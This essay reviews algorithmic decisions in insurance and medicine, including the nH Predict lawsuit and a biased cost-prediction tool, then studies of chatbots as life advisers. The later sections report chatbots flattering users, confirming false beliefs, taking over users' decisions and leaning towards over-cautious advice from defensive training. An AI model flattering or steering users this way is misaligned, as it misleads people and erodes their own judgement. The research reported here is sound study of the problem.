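*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined prior authorisation, the approval that insurers often require before treatment can start. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of these requests for care after hospital in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was introducing several kinds of automation at the time, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. According to the company's minutes, refusals rose in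 one case because software found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed.

The subcommittee also found a company presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator used nH Predict to determine the "optimal" place for a patient to go after hospital. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorisation since May 2023, and that medical directors never relied on it to refuse prior authorisation requests.

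### What the court has decided

No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care. The most important decision so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The other two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith, survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care.

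The case therefore depends on whether doctors really made the decisions, as the company promised. The plaintiffs could win without showing that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate, and showing that alone might not be enough.

The judge also let the plaintiffs sue before they had finished Medicare's appeals process. An appeal goes first to an independent review organisation, which can be asked to reconsider, then to an administrative judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that no patient received a final decision. At this early stage, the judge had to assume these allegations were true. He concluded that, if so, appealing would be futile, and that patients who lost care while waiting could suffer harm that later payment would not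 repair.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many more documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data and medical guidelines. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decided coverage, leaving that question for later in the case.

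The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, requires the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October and asked both sides to propose other changes. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other patients. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky, and a judge allowed part of it to proceed in 2025.

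### What appeals can show

The "90 per cent error rate" that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and describes refusals that patients appealed. The other available figures cover different patient groups and years.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of appealed refusals reversed; about 0.2% of patients appealed | Refusals at issue in the lawsuit | Plaintiffs' allegations, 2023–24, as reported by the court and Potter |
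| Nearly 150,000 appeals, up 58% since 2020 | Medicare Advantage in 2022, mostly prior authorisation | Ross and Herman, from a federal database |
| About 12% of 3.2 million refusals appealed; more than 80% of those overturned | All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation in 2023 | Potter, citing industry-wide data |

UnitedHealth denies that the plaintiffs' reversal rates describe its own refusals. Even if the rates are correct, they don't show that 90 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

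At the 2023 rates, patients would appeal about 120 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 96 of those appeals. Nobody reviews the other 880, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.6 per cent, if all 880 were right, to 97.6 per cent, if all were wrong. On the plaintiffs' figures, patients would appeal only 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18 of those appeals, which widens the range to between 0.2 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

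The share of all refusals that were wrong is probably well below the success rate of appeals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor who supports them. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. The result of an appeal also doesn't always show whether the refusal was right. An insurer may reverse a reasonable refusal after the nursing home sends better records, and a patient may lose an appeal she should have won. Millam lost twice, and her bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare should pay for all her treatment.

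A better method is to check a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed. The health department's Office of Inspector General did this for one week in June 2019, using cases from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its 2022 report found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far less than 90 per cent, but the same error rate across the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would mean more than 400,000 wrong refusals. The sample covered many kinds of care, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for nH Predict. A regulator could calculate one by having independent doctors review a random sample of cases in which coordinators used the tool.

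The Senate subcommittee's report says that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal, and which of those appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct bad refusals before sending them, or to approve care for patients likely to appeal and refuse it to equally sick patients who weren't. The summary of the subcommittee's findings doesn't say that UnitedHealthcare did either.

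### Medicare's rules on algorithms

The cases of Walter, Millam and Lokken all began before the current rules took effect in January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must now follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. They may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must base them on published evidence. They must consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

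The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how these rules apply to algorithms. An insurer may use one to predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the criteria. On this reading, stopping payment on the 17th day just because a tool had predicted 16.6 days would break the rules.

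The word "alone" is a difficulty because a doctor may formally make each decision but rarely depart from the prediction, as with the Austrian employment service's score. The Senate subcommittee recommended stronger rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers, and audits of insurers whose refusal rates rise sharply. In November 2024, CMS proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI, mainly to prevent discrimination, but it left them out of the final version in April 2025.

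Other changes may make refusals easier to challenge. From 2026, insurers must give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation, and publish how often they refuse requests and how often appeals succeed. But they can combine the figures for all types of care, so millions of routine approvals could hide a high refusal rate for nursing homes. For this reason, the subcommittee had asked CMS to collect separate figures for each type of care.

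Traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorisation, is also experimenting with algorithms. In a CMS pilot called WISeR, planned for six states from 2026 to 2031, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. CMS says it will adjust these payments according to the quality of the companies' decisions. Without strict checks, though, a company would have a financial reason to prefer clinicians who agree when its software recommends refusal.

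### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also steer patients away from care without refusing anyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed how in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), a study of a commercial tool that a large American hospital used to choose patients for a special programme. The programme was meant to give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study didn't name the tool, but press reports identified it as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

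The tool didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those in roughly the top half.

The assumption failed because Black patients generally received less care than equally sick white patients. They faced more obstacles to treatment, and some had reason to distrust doctors. For the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost about $1,800 less a year. Suppose care for a white patient with four chronic illnesses costs $8,000 a year, care for a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $6,200, and the cutoff for extra help is $7,000. The tool predicts both costs correctly, but only the white patient gets extra help.

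In the hospital's records, Black patients at the score that led to automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

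The researchers then trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, using the same kinds of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7 per cent in the illness model. The researchers also worked with the tool's maker on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. Under the original tool, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. In a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, the combined version reduced this excess illness by 84 per cent.

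The data came from 2013 to 2015, so the results don't describe current tools, but they show why testing an algorithm's accuracy isn't enough. The original tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an audit that checked only those predictions. The same concern applies to nH Predict, because how long similar patients stayed in a nursing home isn't the same as how long a patient needs to stay.

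### A ranking that assumes what patients want

Even a tool that predicts health well may recommend the wrong treatment for a particular patient, as the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. Ranking treatments requires a measure of what makes one better than another, such as how long patients survive. If the designers choose that measure and the patient never learns of it, their view of what matters replaces the patient's.

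McDougall thinks this could bring back paternalism. Doctors used to decide what was best for patients. Medicine has since moved towards shared decision making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient says what matters to her. A fixed ranking could undo some of that progress, even if the doctor wants to involve the patient.

Imagine two patients, Irene and Kofi, with the same cancer and the same outlook. With treatment A they would live for 30 months on average, but with constant fatigue and numb hands. With treatment B they would live for 24 months with few side effects. A system that ranks treatments by survival will put A first for both.

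Irene wants to see her granddaughter finish school in just over two years, and can put up with numb hands. She thinks a month on A is worth 0.95 of a month on B, so 30 months on A are worth 28.5 months on B to her. B offers only 24, so she should choose A. Kofi is a violinist, and thinks a month in which he can't play is worth only 0.6 of one in which he can. To him, 30 months on A are worth 18 months on B, so he should choose B. A patient should prefer A only if a month on it is worth more than 0.8 of a month on B to them (24 ÷ 30). The system ranks the treatments by survival, which treats a month on either as equally good, although no medical evidence can establish that for Kofi.

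Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall fails to distinguish advice from decisions. Watson gave recommendations, and doctors and patients could still choose something else. He also thinks machine learning could make treatment more personal, because it can draw on far more information about each patient.

Di Nucci is right that a ranking doesn't force Kofi to choose A. But it may influence him more than he realises, especially if he takes "first" to mean best for him when it means longest survival. More data about his tumour would not correct this, because the ranking leaves out how much he cares about playing the violin. The system would need to take that preference as input, or at least show him what the ranking measures.

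Doctors also misjudge what patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71 per cent of breast cancer patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent of patients did. An algorithm that ranks treatments by survival might therefore serve some patients better than a doctor who guesses what they want, though it would apply the same assumption to everyone who uses it.

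### Asking patients what matters

McDougall wants treatment-ranking systems to be "value-flexible", so that the order of treatments changes with a patient's goals. Irene and Kofi could each say how they would trade survival against side effects, and the system would give them different lists.

Patient decision aids already do a simpler version of this. They are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options for a medical decision and help patients work out what matters to them. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. Patients who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than those who received usual care. They were also about 75 per cent more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, although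 that result comes from only 21 of the trials.

There is less evidence for aids that use AI. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested one in a randomised trial of 129 patients with knee arthritis who were considering joint replacement. It combined information about treatments, questions about the patient's preferences, and a personal forecast of the benefits and risks of surgery. Patients who used it made better-informed decisions and felt more involved in them than patients who received only educational material. They were also more likely to get the treatment they preferred (84 per cent compared with 73 per cent), but in a trial of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the forecast added to the questions and information.

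These results support McDougall's proposal, but asking patients about their values doesn't guarantee that the answers will affect the advice. A hospital could test a system by entering Irene's answers and then Kofi's, with the same medical details. If the system ranks A first both times, the answers haven't changed its recommendation.

Patients may also find the questions hard to answer. Kofi has never lived with numb hands. He may overestimate how much he would mind, since people often adapt to disability better than they expect, or he may be right that a life without music would be much worse for him. As with Nell's choice between nursing and philosophy, no neutral scale settles whether his present or his future values should count. But he may be able to try treatment A for a few weeks and see how his hands respond before committing to it. If the system recorded his answers only once, before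 treatment began, it would miss what he learned.

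## General chatbots as advisers on life decisions

A hospital's software can include a question about Kofi's violin because its designers know which decision he faces. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, isn't limited to one kind of decision. The same person may use it to fix a spreadsheet and to ask whether to leave her job or her husband. ChatGPT's college planner tracks a pupil's deadlines, but ordinary ChatGPT will also discuss whether she should go to college at all.

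People who ask a general chatbot for advice can ignore it, so in one respect they are freer than most people in the earlier cases, where others could place them in a course or stop paying for their care. Part of the danger is that companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people may approve of advice that flatters them or makes a decision for them.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that by August 2025 people were bringing ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions" as well as searches and coding. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people wanted personal guidance, meaning that they asked what they themselves should do. "Should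 I take this job?" would count, but a question about average salaries would not.

Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of the guidance conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Career guidance was only about 1.5 per cent of all the conversations, but at a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that share would be 1.5 million a day.

Claude's users are not typical of the population, and an AI model did the sorting, so these shares are approximate. They also don't show how much the advice influenced people's decisions. About 22 per cent of people mentioned also looking for support from family, friends, professionals or other websites. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Like Zhang Qi in Guangzhou, they may have nobody to check the advice.

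### Do people follow the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the largest trial of whether people follow personal advice from chatbots (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In July 2025, 2,302 UK residents each talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, a popular OpenAI model at the time. Participants first chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions.

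In eight conditions, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen subject, covering every combination of three settings: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions or general advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants returned to report whether they had followed any advice and how they felt.

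Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6 per cent said they had followed it. The control group talked about hobbies, but the chatbot made suggestions there too, and 59.5 per cent said they had followed them. The 16-point gap doesn't measure how far the chatbot changed anyone's plans, because trying a new knitting pattern is a different kind of act from asking for a pay rise, and no group took advice from a human. Some participants would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway. Those who said straight after the conversation that they meant to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so. But people were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is hard to explain if they only wanted approval for existing plans.

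Of the participants who actually discussed careers, 65 per cent reported following the advice, compared with 73 per cent of those who discussed health. One reason may be that going for a walk is easier to do within three weeks than changing jobs.

The safety and concreteness settings made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Access to personal details raised the share who followed it from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This effect is small, and plausible values range from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a commercial chatbot may remember dozens or hundreds of conversations, so its effect could be larger.

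Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned about high-stakes advice. An AI model graded each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People reported following high-stakes advice in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. That may be right, but the researchers didn't assign the stakes at random, and people may have followed serious advice because it was good, such as advice to see a doctor about chest pains.

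### No lasting gain in well-being

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't. This was just as true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may only show that people who are ready to change something also tend to feel better. At the follow-up, participants whose chatbot had their personal details reported slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

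This result is easy to overstate, because three weeks is too short to tell whether a change of career was wise, and good advice can make a person feel worse for a while. Still, the trial suggests that high take-up is poor evidence of benefit, so a company could not show that it had helped its users by reporting that three-quarters of them followed its advice.

The trial also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and they may have wanted to seem cooperative. They had one short conversation, in one country, with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. It was rarely needed, since only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, but the safety results don't describe a chatbot without the filter.

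Longer trials suggest that the influence of advice changes with repetition. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had the results of a survey about the user, and a third's had no personal information. People's reported willingness to take the advice rose over the five days in all three groups. Personalisation lowered it at first, the opposite of what the British trial found. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day, so its memories can't explain the lower willingness in that group. The instructions to personalise may have made it sound presumptuous.

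After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The survey group showed no such fall for friends and experts. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish that the chatbot caused the fall. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If that holds for advice too, people may gradually come to prefer a chatbot as their adviser without ever deciding to.

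### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Trials show how people respond to advice that researchers arranged. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

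They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is close to losing autonomy as defined here, but it also includes having false beliefs. The term doesn't cover every loss of skill. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no less able to go where she wants.

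| Form | How a conversation creates the risk | Severe example | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms her belief in a government plot | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | She trusts only its ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions that depend on her values to the chatbot | She hands over decisions in many parts of her life | 0.018% of conversations |

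Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when the subject was personal. They appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

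These figures measure potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. Suppose two users ask Claude to write a resignation letter and both reply "perfect, sending it now". One has wanted to leave for years and hates writing letters, while the other has just had a bad week. The first has saved herself an hour and the second may have made a serious mistake, but their transcripts could be identical. Sharma and colleagues compare the risk to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what she understands about her illness, so harm is possible, but whether it occurs depends on how the doctor uses that power.

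The last column of the table counts only cases in which the transcript contained evidence of harm. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are likely higher, because most people who regret a message probably don't return to tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief don't know there is anything to report.

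Classification errors could push the figures the other way, so the ranking of subjects is more reliable than any single percentage. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes alone would amount to 0.05 per cent of conversations, two-thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion. In tests, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but an error of one level is enough to confuse "moderate" with "severe".

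### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgement gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People can only rate an answer lower for harm they have noticed, so the ratings would miss the cases where people have been most thoroughly misled.

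Users' ratings are not enough to show that people like being disempowered. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. A thumbs up also applies to the whole conversation, so users might give one for Claude's warmth or a well-written letter. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left more of the decision to them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or praise users more than is warranted. Anthropic's examples include telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

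In an experiment that Cheng and colleagues first reported in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that the researchers had made less sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings straight after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice had helped them.

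Anthropic's 2026 analysis found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. About a third of all the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, so the rate across all other subjects, including careers, averaged roughly 7 per cent.

Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, at 18 per cent compared with 9 per cent when they didn't. Users who argue for a plan may therefore get a less independent view of it. Anthropic suggests this is because Claude gets only one side of the story and is trained to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure.

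To reduce this sycophancy, Anthropic invented relationship scenarios based on the ways users had pushed back. During training, Claude generated two replies to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 4.7, one of its newest models at the time, on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder for the model to change direction.

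In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the retraining contributed. The test used unusually difficult conversations, so the result doesn't mean the rate in ordinary use fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent. A less sycophantic model also doesn't necessarily give better advice, since it could stick to a bad judgement.

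Flattery may also affect whether people act on advice. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no link between a conversation's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. But when they examined several parts of sycophancy, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. This finding needs a proper test because they found it only by looking at the parts separately.

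### How approval can shape advice

A common way to train a chatbot is to show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies the preference model scores highly.

Suppose Nell, a nursing student, has had a miserable week on a ward and asks a chatbot whether to switch to philosophy. One reply praises her courage and tells her to switch. Another asks whether the trouble is nursing or this particular ward, and suggests that she speak to her tutor first. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the first reply, a preference model trained on their choices learns to score similar replies more highly. Imagine that a year later 60 per cent of students who got the cautious reply are glad of what they did, compared with 45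 per cent of those who got the enthusiastic one. The training doesn't take this difference into account, because the raters judged the replies within a minute.

The same process can reward telling users what to do, because a reply that settles the question feels more useful at the end of a hard day than one that leaves the user to decide. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that companies have commercial reasons to keep users satisfied and returning, but rarely learn how a decision turned out. Even if they did, they would struggle to tell which of forty replies had been decisive.

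This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the model scored highest. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, choosing from more replies should have produced more of them, but the rate did not change substantially.

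This preference model did not push Claude towards taking over people's decisions, as training on thumbs-up ratings alone might have, but it didn't prevent this either. The AI that judged the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. Companies now train models on written principles as well as people's choices, as Anthropic did for relationships, so the effect of training on approval depends on what they combine it with.

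Training can also tilt advice towards caution. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot. It attributes the direction of the chatbot's effects on their care to "defensive guardrails" from the model's training. A developer that worries about blame may want patients to be more careful than their health system would want them to be. The user sees only the advice, so she can't tell whether it leans towards pleasing her or protecting the company.

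### When someone asks to be told what to do

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" when you ask whether to break up with your boyfriend, but should ask questions and help you weigh the pros and cons. VICE's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* welcomed the change. But this approach may not help someone who has already weighed the pros and cons for months and just wants to know whether to stay in nursing.

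There is a good case for giving Nell a direct answer. Part of running one's own life is choosing which decisions to hand over, and people often hand them to doctors, accountants and relatives. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself. A chatbot that answers Nell's question with three more questions puts its designers' view of how she ought to decide above her own. If they do this for her good, it is paternalism, however gentle it sounds. It is also hardest on people who have nobody else to ask, since a student with a well-informed relative can get a direct answer at home.

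But a wish to be told what to do on a bad evening may be the wish for relief from a hard choice that Ullmann-Margalit described, rather than a settled view about how to run one's life. A confident chatbot can easily provide that relief. What Nell hands over also matters. An accountant can fill in her tax return because they both know what she wants from it. Whether she should remain a nurse depends on what she cares about, and if she doesn't tell the chatbot, it has to guess. It may make different assumptions for different people, as the audit of salary advice showed for women and men. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) reports that models gave people in less powerful roles more encouragement to defer and people in more powerful roles more support for asserting themselves.

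Getting advice from a chatbot may also be part of the reason people want more direction from it. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people became more willing each day to accept the chatbot's suggestions, whichever version they used. If using a chatbot makes people want more direction from it, that wish is weak evidence that they should get it.

The first argument seems stronger when a person asks outright, and the second when a company infers the wish from ratings. Nell can explain or withdraw her request to "just tell me", and honouring it respects her. A user who gave a thumbs up to a firm answer about a landlord did not ask for firmer answers about her marriage, or for everyone else to get them. Training a model on millions of ratings fits it to an average preference, which may not be Nell's.

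A chatbot could also answer Nell directly without choosing her values for her. It might recommend that she leave if she dislikes looking after patients, but finish the placement if she dislikes only this ward. This gives her a recommendation and makes clear which judgement it depends on. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* argues that in high-stakes cases an AI should also question how the person is approaching the decision, for instance by asking whether to involve more people. Asking one such question would not greatly burden someone who wants an answer.

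Sharma and colleagues found that users at risk of action distortion usually came back for instructions at each next step, rather than handing over bigger and bigger decisions within a conversation. If Nell does this for three years, she may get sensible advice at every step and still drift, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, into a career she never chose. A chatbot with a record of those conversations could point this out to her.

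### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in to this mode, and companies could keep ordinary approval training for tasks such as coding. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

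To train such a mode, a company would need some measure of how advice turned out. The cheapest option would be to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. A more expensive option would be to train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its opening. The most expensive would be to ask willing users about their regrets and progress days or weeks later, then favour the kinds of conversation that had turned out well.

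The last approach comes closest to measuring what matters, but the effects may be very small. In the British trial, which had more than 2,000 participants, well-being differed very little between versions of the chatbot. A company would need an enormous number of follow-ups to learn which way of advising on careers leaves people better off, and some of the answers would take years.

Critics could object that this is paternalism, because the company decides what is good for users and trains a chatbot to push them towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would opt in, see a short reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch modes. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want auditors to check these too. They also point out that approval training already has a chosen aim, which is to please the user at the end of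 each reply.

This answers the objection that the mode would be forced on people. Someone who hires a strict coach isn't a victim of paternalism when the coach is strict. But it doesn't settle what the model should aim for. A model trained on later satisfaction would steer Nell into nursing, even though she first preferred philosophy. It would tend to favour any path that people come to like, whatever they valued beforehand. It could also reduce regret by encouraging cautious choices, or by persuading people afterwards that they had chosen well.

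The company could instead measure progress towards goals that Nell had set before the advice. That would protect her present values, but if she discovered on the ward that she cared about something else, it would count as a failure. Collecting both measures would at least show when they conflict. The chatbot could then tell Nell that students like her usually grow to love nursing but give up what they first wanted, and leave her to decide how much that matters.

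## What consent to long-term AI guidance would require

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would opt in to their long-term mode. But a student who opts in at nineteen may still be taking the system's advice at twenty-five. By then the company will have changed the software several times, and she will have changed too, perhaps partly because of the advice. It is hard to say what she agreed to, or whether she would have recognised the result at nineteen.

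### The medical model and where it strains

Medicine has the most developed account of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century. A doctor must tell the patient what matters about a treatment (disclosure), and the patient must grasp it (understanding). She must also be free from other people's control (voluntariness) and able to make the decision (competence). *Informed Consent* on Encyclopedia.com sets out the account of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who add that she must authorise a particular plan. A patient who consents to a knee replacement knows what the surgeon will do, roughly what can go wrong, and when the treatment will be over.

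Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), apply medicine's conditions for consent to AI assistants. They doubt that accepting terms at first use is enough, because users can't foresee everything they will later use an assistant for. Someone who signs up for help with essays may be asking about her marriage two years later. The company can't foresee the effects either. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, five days of advice measurably changed whom people felt comfortable asking for help, but nobody has measured the effects of five years of advice. People consent to unknown risks in medical trials, but those trials have a written protocol and an end date, and often a committee that can stop them early.

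A new user may know that chatbots flatter people, but that understanding fades. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a warning at sign-up will fail when the user needs it, because people forget such warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

Consent becomes less voluntary as leaving becomes harder. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't register for a support programme because his assistant already guides him around the city. He chose the assistant freely, but if he later wants to give it up, he has nothing to replace it. Someone whose adviser holds three years of her history would also find it hard to leave, though less so.

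Competence to consent also varies over time. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, point out that a person who isn't vulnerable in January may be in March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. A check at registration would miss the change, even though those are the months when people ask whether to change their lives.

### When the company changes the adviser

AI companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant, and Lange argues that consent to one version doesn't cover a revised one. The clearest evidence of harm from such changes comes from companion chatbots. After the makers of one chatbot changed its behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

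The damage would be harder to notice with a career adviser. Suppose Nell has used a cautious assistant for two years and learned that it suggests drastic steps only when things are bad. The company then makes it bolder. When it tells her to leave nursing, she takes this as a rare warning from an adviser she knows, although the new version gives the same advice to many people in her position.

Lange treats the developer as a fiduciary who, like a trustee, has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. On this view, the developer owes Nell notice before a material change, reasons she can evaluate, access to her history, and time to leave. Lange also claims that if a company makes its assistant push back more because it believes this is good for users, the company wrongs those who never authorised the change, even if it announces the change and is right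 about the benefit.

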